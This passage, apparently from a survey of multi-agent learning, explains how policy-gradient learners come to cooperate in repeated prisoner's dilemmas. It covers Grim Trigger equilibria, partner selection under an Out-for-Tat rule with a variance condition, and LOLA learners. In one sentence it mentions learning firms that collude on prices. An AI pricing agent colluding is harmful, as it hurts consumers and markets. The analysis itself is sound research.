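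In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, Martucci and colleagues found that the discount factor and the exploration rate determine whether the only equilibrium is always-defect, the only one is Grim Trigger, or both exist. Grim Trigger is a cooperative equilibrium in which a player responds to defection by defecting. The size of α affects the choice of equilibrium only when both exist. A smaller α then enlarges the basin of attraction of whichever equilibrium the differences in value favour.

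Martucci and colleagues also prove that these learners converge to an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games if the batches are large enough. From any starting point in such a game, some sequence of best responses, made by one player at a time, leads to an equilibrium. The proof does not establish whether the equilibrium the learners reach will be a good one.

### Choosing partners

Players can learn to cooperate even if their strategies contain no reciprocity. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models a strategy as a single probability of cooperating. Players belong to a large population, and a fixed rule determines whether a pair stays together for the next round. Under the Out-for-Tat rule, they stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each player gets a new partner at random.

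Suppose an episode lasts two rounds. A player who defects in the first always gets a new partner, who cooperates with the population's average probability. A player who cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and such partners are more likely than average to cooperate again. The expected gain in the partner's second-round cooperation works out as exactly the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Cooperation costs c in each round, so the players learn to cooperate more if

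b × variance > 2c

If half the population cooperates with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and b must be more than 12.5 times c. The variance cannot exceed 1/4, so with two rounds b must always be more than 8 times c. The payoffs used earlier, b = 2 and c = 1, fall far short of this. The condition is easier to meet in longer episodes because a good partnership can last longer.

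The opposite rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defect, has the same effect over two rounds, since a defector risks staying paired with another defector. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the players' actions don't affect whom they meet, and Russell and colleagues prove that the population learns to defect.

Partner choice gives players a reason to cooperate within an episode. The ordinary gradient includes this benefit because the matching rule is fixed, so players don't need to predict anyone's learning. But the incentive depends on differences between players, because if everyone is equally cooperative, a new partner is as good as the old one. Russell and colleagues prove that a population with enough initial variation becomes more cooperative under Out-for-Tat but doesn't reach full cooperation.

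### One route to cooperation among several

The indirect term is enough to cause cooperation under some conditions, as Shcherbinin and colleagues found when they added only peer learning to the ordinary gradient. But it isn't necessary, since Wolfe and Plotkin's slow learners and Russell and colleagues' selective partners became more cooperative without it, and Wang and Wu's firms can collude without it.

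All these ways of reaching cooperation, including the indirect term, work only in games where cooperating can bring a later reward. The reward may come from a reciprocal strategy, the threat of punishment or keeping a good partner. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma between strangers, with the standard payoffs, offers none of these, so even LOLA learners defect.
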